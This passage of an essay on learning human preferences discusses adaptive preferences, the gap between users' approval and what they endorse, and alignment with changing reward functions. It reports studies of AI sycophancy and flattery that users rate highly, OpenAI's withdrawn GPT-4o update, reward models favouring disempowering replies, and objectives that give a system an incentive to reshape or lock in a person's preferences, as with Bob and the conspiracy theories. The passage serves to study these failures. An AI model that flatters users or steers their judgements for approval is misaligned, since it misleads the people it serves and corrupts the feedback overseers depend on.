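Critics reply that this reading underestimates the women. Uma Narayan's essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in partial seclusion and wear the veil outside the home. The women complain that the veil is uncomfortable and that seclusion has limited their education and movement. They also value the modesty and social standing that come with veiling, and they know how refusing would harm them and their families. They cannot keep the parts they like and drop the rest, so they knowingly accept the whole practice. Narayan thinks it is wrong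 to describe them either as prisoners, on whom others impose the practice entirely by force, or as dupes, who have accepted the ideas behind it without question.

If Narayan is right, a person can say "yes" sincerely and after careful thought without endorsing everything the answer covers. The care worker's "I am content" may cover the night shifts, the higher pay that comes with them, the afternoons with her children and her manager's goodwill. The assistant could separate these by asking what she would change if everything else stayed the same. She might reply that she would give up the nights immediately if she could keep the afternoons. Her original answer would still be true, but a learner would have been wrong to infer from it that she likes working nights.

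Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but warns against finding them everywhere. According to Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Khader defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and if we do not think the person would have formed it under better conditions. Elster's definition concerns only how the preference arose, so it includes many cases that Khader's excludes. If the care worker has stopped wanting to work with a particular colleague because the rota never allowed it, Elster might call the change adaptive, but Khader would not, because nothing essential to a good life is at stake.

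Robeyns also reports three mistakes that Khader thinks outsiders tend to make. They may mistake an external constraint for a psychological trait, for example by concluding that the care worker lacks ambition when in fact no daytime childcare is available. They may misread a trade-off, for example by assuming that she doesn't value sleep when she is giving it up to pay for her daughter's schooling. And they may fail to recognise a good life in a culture or class they don't know. Khader also rejects the assumption that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy in general. Someone who expects low pay may still make shrewd decisions about everything else.

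A designer who takes these warnings seriously would not build a system that discounts everything poor or dependent people say. The care worker's "yes" to night shifts might be unreliable even if what she says about which clients she works well with is entirely reliable. Her reasons for agreeing to nights would be more useful than the "yes" itself, because they could show whether she wants to work them, has no alternative, or would accept them for the pay.

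Other philosophers doubt that adaptation explains what is wrong in Nussbaum's cases. Harriet Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), argues that women like Jayamma and Vasanti are making the best of bad options and do not prefer the lives they have. Jayamma prefers low wages to none, and would presumably prefer fair wages to either. Nothing is wrong with her preferences, and she is badly off because so few of them are satisfied. Baber therefore sees no need to give up the view that a good life is one in which people get what they want.

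On Baber's reading, the problem is one of choice sets, which Freedman and colleagues studied in simulations. Jayamma's "yes" ranks her job above the alternatives she had, and the learner wrongly assumes that better ones were among them. The remedy is to ask her to rank options she doesn't currently have, including equal pay. If she puts equal pay first without hesitation, Baber is probably right about her. The test is not conclusive, because people sometimes regain a wish they had given up as soon as they hear it might come true. But in either case, the system would learn that her earlier "yes" was not an objection to a raise.

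Baber's account seems less likely to cover everyone in Vasanti's position. A woman who thinks abuse is part of marriage might not rank a marriage without it above her own, because she does not see such a marriage as a real possibility. Her ranking of the options she can imagine may then be complete and sincere but still omit the one that matters most.

Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that the adaptive origin of a preference explains very little of why such cases trouble us. If Vasanti had come to tolerate abuse after a childhood full of opportunities, the abuse would be just as bad for her. And if she had learned to enjoy cheap food because she could not afford anything better, few people would see a serious problem. The harm seems to lie in what happens to her, however she came to accept it.

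Dorsey may be right about what makes these lives bad, but a learner has to estimate what the person would endorse or choose if her situation changed, and the history of a preference is relevant to that estimate. A taste for cheap food that came from poverty may fade when the poverty ends. If Dorsey is right, though, proof that the care worker has adapted would not by itself show that night work is bad for her or that the assistant should move her. That would take evidence about night work, such as its effects on her health.

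### When unequal answers become data

Gabriel applies Sen's argument to AI. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they have come to believe they are entitled to less. A system that responds to their preferences, alone or together with their stated intentions, would then act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Gabriel gives this as a reason why perfectly aligning a system with the preferences people show in their behaviour would not guarantee an ethical result.

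Some evidence suggests that disadvantage systematically affects aspirations. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed British children born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to. A system that recommended courses based on such choices might steer poorer students away from school while appearing to respect their preferences. Some of the students who left may have had good reasons, such as a family that needed their wages, so lower aspirations may not explain the whole difference. David Clark's review of evidence from poorer countries found only limited support for the claim that adaptation to disadvantage is widespread.

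Gabriel's argument concerns people whose wants have changed, but falsified answers can also put discrimination into the data. Suppose a care company's night staff all dislike night shifts by one unit, as in the earlier calculation, but some of them have visas that depend on the employer. Among staff who can complain without penalty, 27% say they are content, compared with 88% of the visa holders, who face the three-unit penalty. A learner with no term for the penalty infers that the visa holders like night shifts and their colleagues do not, so it assigns the shifts to the visa holders.

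The visa holders may grow used to permanent nights after some years. Their answers would then be sincere and appear to confirm what the system had inferred. A list experiment would find nothing by then, because nobody would be hiding anything. The company could have caught the error by asking both groups in private at the start, because their answers would still have been alike.

The learner could instead assume that the two groups like nights equally and attribute the whole difference to the penalty. That would be correct in this example, but groups sometimes do want different things. A system that always explained away the contentment of people with less power would make the mistake Barnes criticises in those who dismiss disabled people's reports that they are happy. To separate a difference in wants from a difference in risk, the company has to vary the risk, for example by protecting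 some visa holders from any consequences and seeing whether their answers change.

People who rate AI answers for a living are in a comparable position if the firm that pays them can withdraw work without explanation. They may have reason to give the rating they think the firm expects, even if it has never penalised anyone for a different one. How often this happens is part of Lambert's open question about raters' workplaces. A laboratory could measure it by guaranteeing the pay of a random half of its raters, whatever ratings they give, and comparing the two halves' ratings of the same answers.

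## What users' approval of AI systems has been found to track

Most people who use a chatbot at home do not work for the company that runs it and lose nothing by pressing the thumbs-down button under an answer. The fear that might keep the care worker quiet therefore explains little about how these users rate answers. If their approval still differs from what they would endorse, we have to look for other causes, such as what people notice when they rate a single answer or how months of use change them.

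Researchers rarely measure endorsement directly. Since 2025, several teams have instead compared users' approval with indirect evidence about endorsement, such as whether users regretted taking an AI system's advice or benefited from weeks of conversation with it.

### Approval of being agreed with

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. Early tests mostly concerned facts, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader kind, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts what the user said but still validates the user. The 11 leading models tested affirmed users'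 actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models took the writer's side in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

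Some of these people may have been in the right, in which case the endorsement was good advice. Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, reduce this worry. Participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault, although the researchers did not tell them so. Endorsement again raised both their confidence and their ratings of the answer, even though most outsiders would have disagreed with them.

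Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users who give high ratings for these reasons mean to reward independent judgement, but training on their ratings will reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those told it came from an AI rated it lower, but it changed their judgement just as much.

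The experiments had no neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results could therefore mean that people dislike criticism more than they enjoy flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026) found some support for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model four personas: its default, an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one. On a test where a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

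About 400 people then used the personas, half to discuss policies such as a four-day working week and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective persona, which pushed back, less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic personas above the default. The default may already have been agreeable enough, since it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. The accuracy scores came from separate tests, and whether to adopt a four-day week is a matter of opinion, so participants were not knowingly choosing errors over correct answers. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona had given the feedback.

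Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. Both are stated preferences, but the survey asked about AI in general, while the ratings came from people who had just used a particular model, which in some cases had disagreed with them. The raters may endorse truthfulness and still resent being corrected. They may also value respect, and may have rated the objective persona lower because of its manner.

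Another experiment did include a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice. Some people, then, do like affirmation for its own sake, and their choice is good evidence of how the conversation felt but much weaker evidence of the quality of the advice.

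### Approval as a training signal

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Its early assessment was that this change, together with others involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

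Before releasing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

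OpenAI looked at both what users said and what they did, so comparing their stated and revealed preferences would not have exposed the problem. It is less clear whether users later disowned their approval. The company mentions user feedback among its reasons for withdrawing the update, but neither statement gives the number of people who liked the new version at first and then changed their minds.

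### What users rated highly and what they regretted

Some users say in the conversation itself that they regret following an AI's advice, so researchers can compare regret with ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for such signs. Its central concept is *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. The paper defines values as principles that guide a person across many situations, so the concept is closer to endorsement than to momentary liking.

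The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for them that does not express their position.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has this potential if a user keeps asking who is right in a quarrel and the AI keeps giving verdicts. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of those given by humans.

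The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because the AI sycophantically validated what the user already thought, and the AI seldom invented falsehoods.

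For ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in various groups of conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
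| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement or acted against their own values | Substantially below average |

The last row includes people who sent a message the AI had written for them and then felt that "it wasn't me". Their low ratings are unsurprising because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. The second row is more informative because users who came to believe in conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance by the police, mostly kept believing in them, and users with false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm they have noticed, but not for harm that consists partly in their not noticing it.

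If users give a thumbs-up more often in conversations with the potential for disempowerment, then by Bayes' rule each thumbs-up is slight evidence of that potential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of rated conversations have it, and that users approve of 80% of these and 70% of the others. A thumbs-up then raises the probability from 5% to about 5.7%. The increase is small, but a learner that takes approval as a sign that the AI left the user's judgement intact would update in the wrong direction.

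Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply without the potential for disempowerment, so users might have preferred a warm but more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The true number of regrets is probably higher than the number recorded, because the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next and so missed anyone who regretted the advice later but never told the AI.

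Developers usually train a model on more than thumbs-up ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They prepared 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 possible replies to each. They used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over which reply is kept, so the share of disempowering replies among those kept would rise with N if the model tended to score them above other replies, and fall if it tended to score them below.

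Neither happened to any great extent. This is better than users' ratings alone would have suggested, perhaps because training for honesty and harmlessness offset some of the effect of users' approval. But the reward model did not reliably discourage disempowering replies. The AI that classified the replies also sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

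### Liking and wanting

A single rating cannot show whether approval lasts. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek out or continue the experience. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as can happen with gambling or drugs. A high rating mostly reflects liking, while regular use may reflect wanting. Neither is the same as endorsement. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, has a strong craving for a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to take it.

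Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured liking and wanting separately in two randomised trials with people in the UK. They altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version was warm and funny, talked about its supposed feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the least was formal and distant. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

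After the first conversation, participants in the longer trial rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, about half because participants tired of the relationship-seeking versions and the rest because they grew to like the distant ones. Overall, they did not find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful. A developer who relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated the difference in engagement a month later by a factor of almost three.

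By contrast, wanting increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers call *separation distress*. It was about 6 points higher among people who had the relationship-seeking versions, and although it rose in every group over the month, it rose faster in theirs. People with these versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, although they felt less understood by the AI over time. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being showed no discernible benefit from talking to the relationship-seeking versions.

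These averages combine very different individual patterns. Liking and wanting rose together for 45.2% of participants and fell together for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more over time without wanting it more, while 23.0% wanted it more and liked it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more would end up wanting the AI more while liking it less. The effect on any one user is therefore small but could matter for a product with millions of users.

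Separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can also be sad to lose something they rightly value. Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Friendships also become less exciting while attachment grows, and nobody thinks this makes them unhealthy. Kirk and colleagues reply that friends usually come to understand each other better and benefit from the relationship, whereas these participants felt less understood and were no better off. This is reasonable, although four weeks is a short time in which to detect a benefit. Neither the participants' sadness nor their well-being scores show whether they would stand by their attachment.

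Users' approval of a sycophantic AI can last for weeks. In another part of their research, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. Participants with the sycophantic AI consistently found it more understanding and helpful than those with the neutral AI found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

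People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, so the change seems to lie in how they experienced that time. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Perhaps an AI that affirms everything makes ordinary friends seem less understanding by comparison. The drop was small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so other teams should try to reproduce the result.

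Asking people to rate the AI again after a few weeks would have revealed the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found, but not the drop in participants' satisfaction with other people, because they went on rating the conversations highly. To detect that drop, a researcher would have to ask about the rest of their lives. Repeat use is no more reliable a guide if, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, the AI people want tomorrow depends partly on the one they use today. A system rewarded for repeat use would then benefit from demand it had created.

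### Dependence experienced as a preference

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (June 2026) predict that long reliance on AI can lead to *preference inversion*, in which people experience their dependence as a preference. This occurs only when a person prefers to keep delegating a task to AI, can no longer do it unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. If the person can still do the task or recognises the loss, their choice counts as rational delegation under the theory.

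Nobody has yet tested preference inversion, and Margondai and colleagues say the model needs empirical validation. There is some evidence that people can lose skills they leave to AI. The paper cites an observational study in which doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for several months became less likely to detect precancerous growths when working without it. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that unaided performance holds up for some time and then deteriorates sharply. A study that followed individuals over time and found only a steady decline would count against the theory.

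A person's approval of an AI could show at most that the first condition holds. Checking the second requires a test without the AI. The third is hard to check by asking, because someone who denies the loss will sincerely say that nothing is wrong. Preference inversion would then resemble an adaptive preference, with the person's options narrowed by the fading of their skills. For example, if the care worker used to arrange shift swaps with her colleagues but has let the scheduling assistant do it for years, she may say that she prefers this and no longer know whom to ask.

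Some users are aware of what they are losing. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about their use of chatbots in the summer of 2025. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day and viewed them more favourably than the others did. A company that looked only at attitudes and use would have taken them for its most satisfied customers.

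Participants' own accounts were less favourable. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code had noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy. Another participant turned to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing it would probably be good to do the work themselves. In Frankfurt's terms, this person has some reservations about acting on the desire to ask the chatbot, and those reservations would not appear in a record of their use. Others seemed to delegate for reasons they accepted. One said they used a chatbot to get through material they did not expect to help them later.

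These young adults do not fit the definition of preference inversion, because they recognised the loss. People who denied such a loss would probably not have called themselves dependent, so a survey that relies on self-description would miss them. The study also relied on people's own accounts of their skills instead of tests, and it cannot show that chatbots caused any decline.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Participants who called themselves dependent still tended to disagree with statements in dependence questionnaires, such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Many of these questionnaires draw on addiction research, whereas participants thought of dependence as using AI often, saving effort and letting AI think for them. A value learner that relied only on these questionnaires would have inferred that almost no participants had a problem.

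### Users who want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the high ratings they found may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, people who approve of being told what to do may sincerely endorse it. An AI that insisted on returning every decision to them would replace their wishes with its designers' ideal of independence. The researchers accept that deference is often harmless. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority.

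One of their artificial conversations supports this explanation. At one in the afternoon, a user who has not eaten and has a report due at five says they can't think straight and asks the AI to decide what they should do. One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises them to eat before going back to the report, but adds that they know their situation better than the AI does and asks which option sounds more doable. The classifier counted the first reply as disempowering, and the reward model gave it the higher score, 0.838 against −0.139. Yet the user seems to lose nothing by following it. The rated conversations included moderate as well as severe cases, and if many of them were like this one, the high ratings are less worrying than they appear.

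A desire to defer fits other cases less well. The users who regretted sending messages the AI had written for them had also deferred to the AI, and some wished they had listened to their own intuition. Wanting to defer explains why they asked for the messages, but their regret suggests they did not endorse deferring on that occasion.

People who defer to a sycophantic AI also misunderstand what it provides. People usually defer to an adviser because they expect the adviser to disagree when they are wrong. A model that agrees with whatever they say repeats their own opinion with more confidence. The participants who told Cheng and colleagues that the flattering model was objective seem to have believed they were getting an independent view. If they had known it would have agreed with the other person just as readily, they would have had much less reason to trust it. Approval that depends on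 this false belief would not count as endorsement on the idealisation accounts.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites research in which participants reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People's willingness to follow an AI's advice therefore depends partly on the reasons it gives, although a sycophantic model may give convincing reasons for whatever they already wanted to do.

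The choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is some of the best evidence for the rival explanation. Participants tried the alternatives before they chose, so their approval of the sycophantic model did not come only from unfamiliarity with other models. But they had talked to each model only briefly, and they mostly valued the sycophantic one for being easy to talk to and understanding them. This suggests that they wanted comfort more than they wanted to hand over decisions. Also, 45.4% chose one of the other two models, so a developer who assumed that everyone wanted affirmation would be wrong about nearly half of the participants.

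To find out whether someone wants to defer to it, a system would have to ask which decisions they want it to make, as well as whether they approve of its answer. The care worker might be happy for the assistant to choose which nights she works, since she is tired of planning, and still want to decide for herself whether she works nights at all. A thumbs-up on next month's rota would not show which of these decisions she meant to leave to the assistant.

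## Which moment's judgement counts when a system can change what people want

After a month of conversations, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial judged their chatbots differently than they had on the first day, partly because of those conversations. A system that optimizes for people's approval can therefore change what they approve of, so its designers have to decide which moment's approval to optimize for.

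*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests, and the choice is even harder if it helped to change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries worked better than urging her to eat well. Alice would eat badly and be sincerely satisfied, although she would have been horrified by that outcome when she set the rule.

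### A decision process in which the reward can change

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

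In this description the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds an evaluative state, θ. It covers everything about the person that affects how they judge a step, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change the state of the world and the person's θ at the same time.

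Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps at which the person would be in some other θ. A sober person, for example, can have firm views on whether friends should let them drive after drinking, but might judge differently once drunk. One action can therefore have several scores, and the process does not specify which the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

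They say a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different sequences of θ from what they would be under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. Nobody has to intend the influence. If the cheapest rota happens to get care staff used to working nights, an assistant that only minimises costs has an influence incentive, even if its designers never told it what staff want.

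The framework assumes that the system knows every reward function and how its actions affect θ. No real system knows this, but the assumption strengthens the results because the problems they reveal would remain even if researchers could perfectly infer what a person wants at any given moment.

A single reward function that treats θ as one more fact about the world still involves a choice about whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a function would have to score each step from the standpoint of some θ. The most natural reading uses the person's θ at the time of that step, which is one such choice.

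### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or, if he has changed, returns him to it. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
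| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob scores the system's actions differently in each state, and each set of scores applies whichever state he is in when the system acts. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

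*Real-time reward* scores each step by the θ Bob is in when the system acts. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob is still in his natural state, and every later one scores 100 because by then he likes them. *Final reward* scores every step by the θ Bob ends up in, so if the system converts him, even the first conspiracy theory scores 100.

| Number of steps | Real-time reward: never show | Real-time reward: always show | Final reward: never show | Final reward: always show |
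|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields less total reward than the alternative over one or two steps, but more from the third step on. Under final reward, converting him is the best policy even if there is only one step, because the total leaves out the objection he would have made beforehand. Switching between the two actions doesn't help under either rule.

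Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward for cases with two evaluative states, no randomness and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive over any sufficiently long horizon. This holds however strongly the person initially objects, because the objection lowers total reward only once, while the gain from the change accumulates over later steps.

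Even if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best for him only if we can compare the scores of his two selves on one scale and add them up over time. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. We could let Bob object more strongly when more is at stake. To prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −800 instead of −100. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

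Real-time reward can favour influencing a person even when both their earlier and later selves prefer inaction. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and after being influenced gives them 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction by five points. Yet over three steps, a system that influences the person twice and then does nothing collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while one that never acts collects 15. The system influences the person only because the later self scores both options higher.

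### Reward lock-in

*Initial reward* scores every step according to the θ the person starts in, so a system cannot gain by changing a judgement it has already recorded. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he loses interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

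They describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, while he still approves of unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging those ways of thinking after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining it periodically may not help, because by then Charlie may sincerely repeat the preferences that it has helped to maintain.

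Initial reward can also create an incentive to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he can only do so by losing that ambition. Once he was a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that used his original judgement would keep encouraging him anyway.

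### Eight answers to the same question

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with its own rule about whose judgement counts.

| Objective | How it scores a course of events | What it resembles in practice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's θ at that step | Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time | Later approval can outweigh an objection to being changed |
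| Final reward | Every step by the θ at the end | RLHF with ratings of finished answers | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by the θ at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long interactions | It locks in early preferences, or leaves the person unhappy, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the θ the person would probably have had at that point without the system | Some research on limiting the influence of recommender systems | It gives up on helping people improve their judgement, and can still cause harmful influence |
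| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | A proposal by Carroll and colleagues | It rules out beneficial influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the current θ | Recommender systems that look one step ahead, or RLHF for single answers | It ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
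| Privileged reward | Every step by one θ that the designers consider correct | Coherent extrapolated volition, or correcting for known biases | Someone has to choose the θ, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Accepts a policy only if every reachable θ rates it at least as highly as inaction, then excludes any that another accepted policy beats for one θ without doing worse for the rest | A proposal by Carroll and colleagues | Often only inaction qualifies |

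The practical comparisons are loose. RLHF resembles final reward if we treat each word of an answer as a step, because the rater judges after reading the whole answer, but it resembles myopic reward if we treat the whole answer as one step. Most raters also judge conversations they took no part in, so the incentive is to influence the rater, for example through flattery or by hiding information. Training a model on users' own ratings at the end of a conversation would match final reward more closely. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, gave more thumbs-up than average, as the converted Bob would.

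Converting Bob is advantageous only from the third step, so myopic reward could discourage it. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to avoid clickbait, because users click now and lose trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon also lets a system find strategies that build addictive habits.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, based on which it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it eventually behaves like a system that plans ahead.

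### Why the cautious rule usually recommends doing nothing

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. The "Pareto" part then removes any remaining policy if another is better under one θ and no worse under the others.

In Bob's case, each conspiracy theory the system shows instead of doing nothing lowers the natural Bob's total by 110 points and raises the converted Bob's total by 200. Showing even one therefore breaks the rule, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it. Inaction is the only option that passes here, and it passes in every case because no self can rate inaction as worse than inaction.

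ParetoUD does sometimes allow a system to act. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to pursue either career. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they pursued, but the future cook and the future teacher both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining undecided would be worst. The rule therefore permits the system to encourage either career, but does not determine which one it should encourage.

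A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. If the care worker is already on nights, doing nothing means leaving her there, and the scheduling assistant could move her to days only if that satisfied both the self who has grown used to nights and the self who would come to prefer days. If she had started on days, the same rule would have protected her from a move to nights. ParetoUD therefore protects whichever rota the employer had in place when the assistant arrived.

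### The same numbers with a happier story

Most readers will side with the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues test that intuition with a different story that uses the same numbers. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. While she is tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. Once she is energetic, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she will object.

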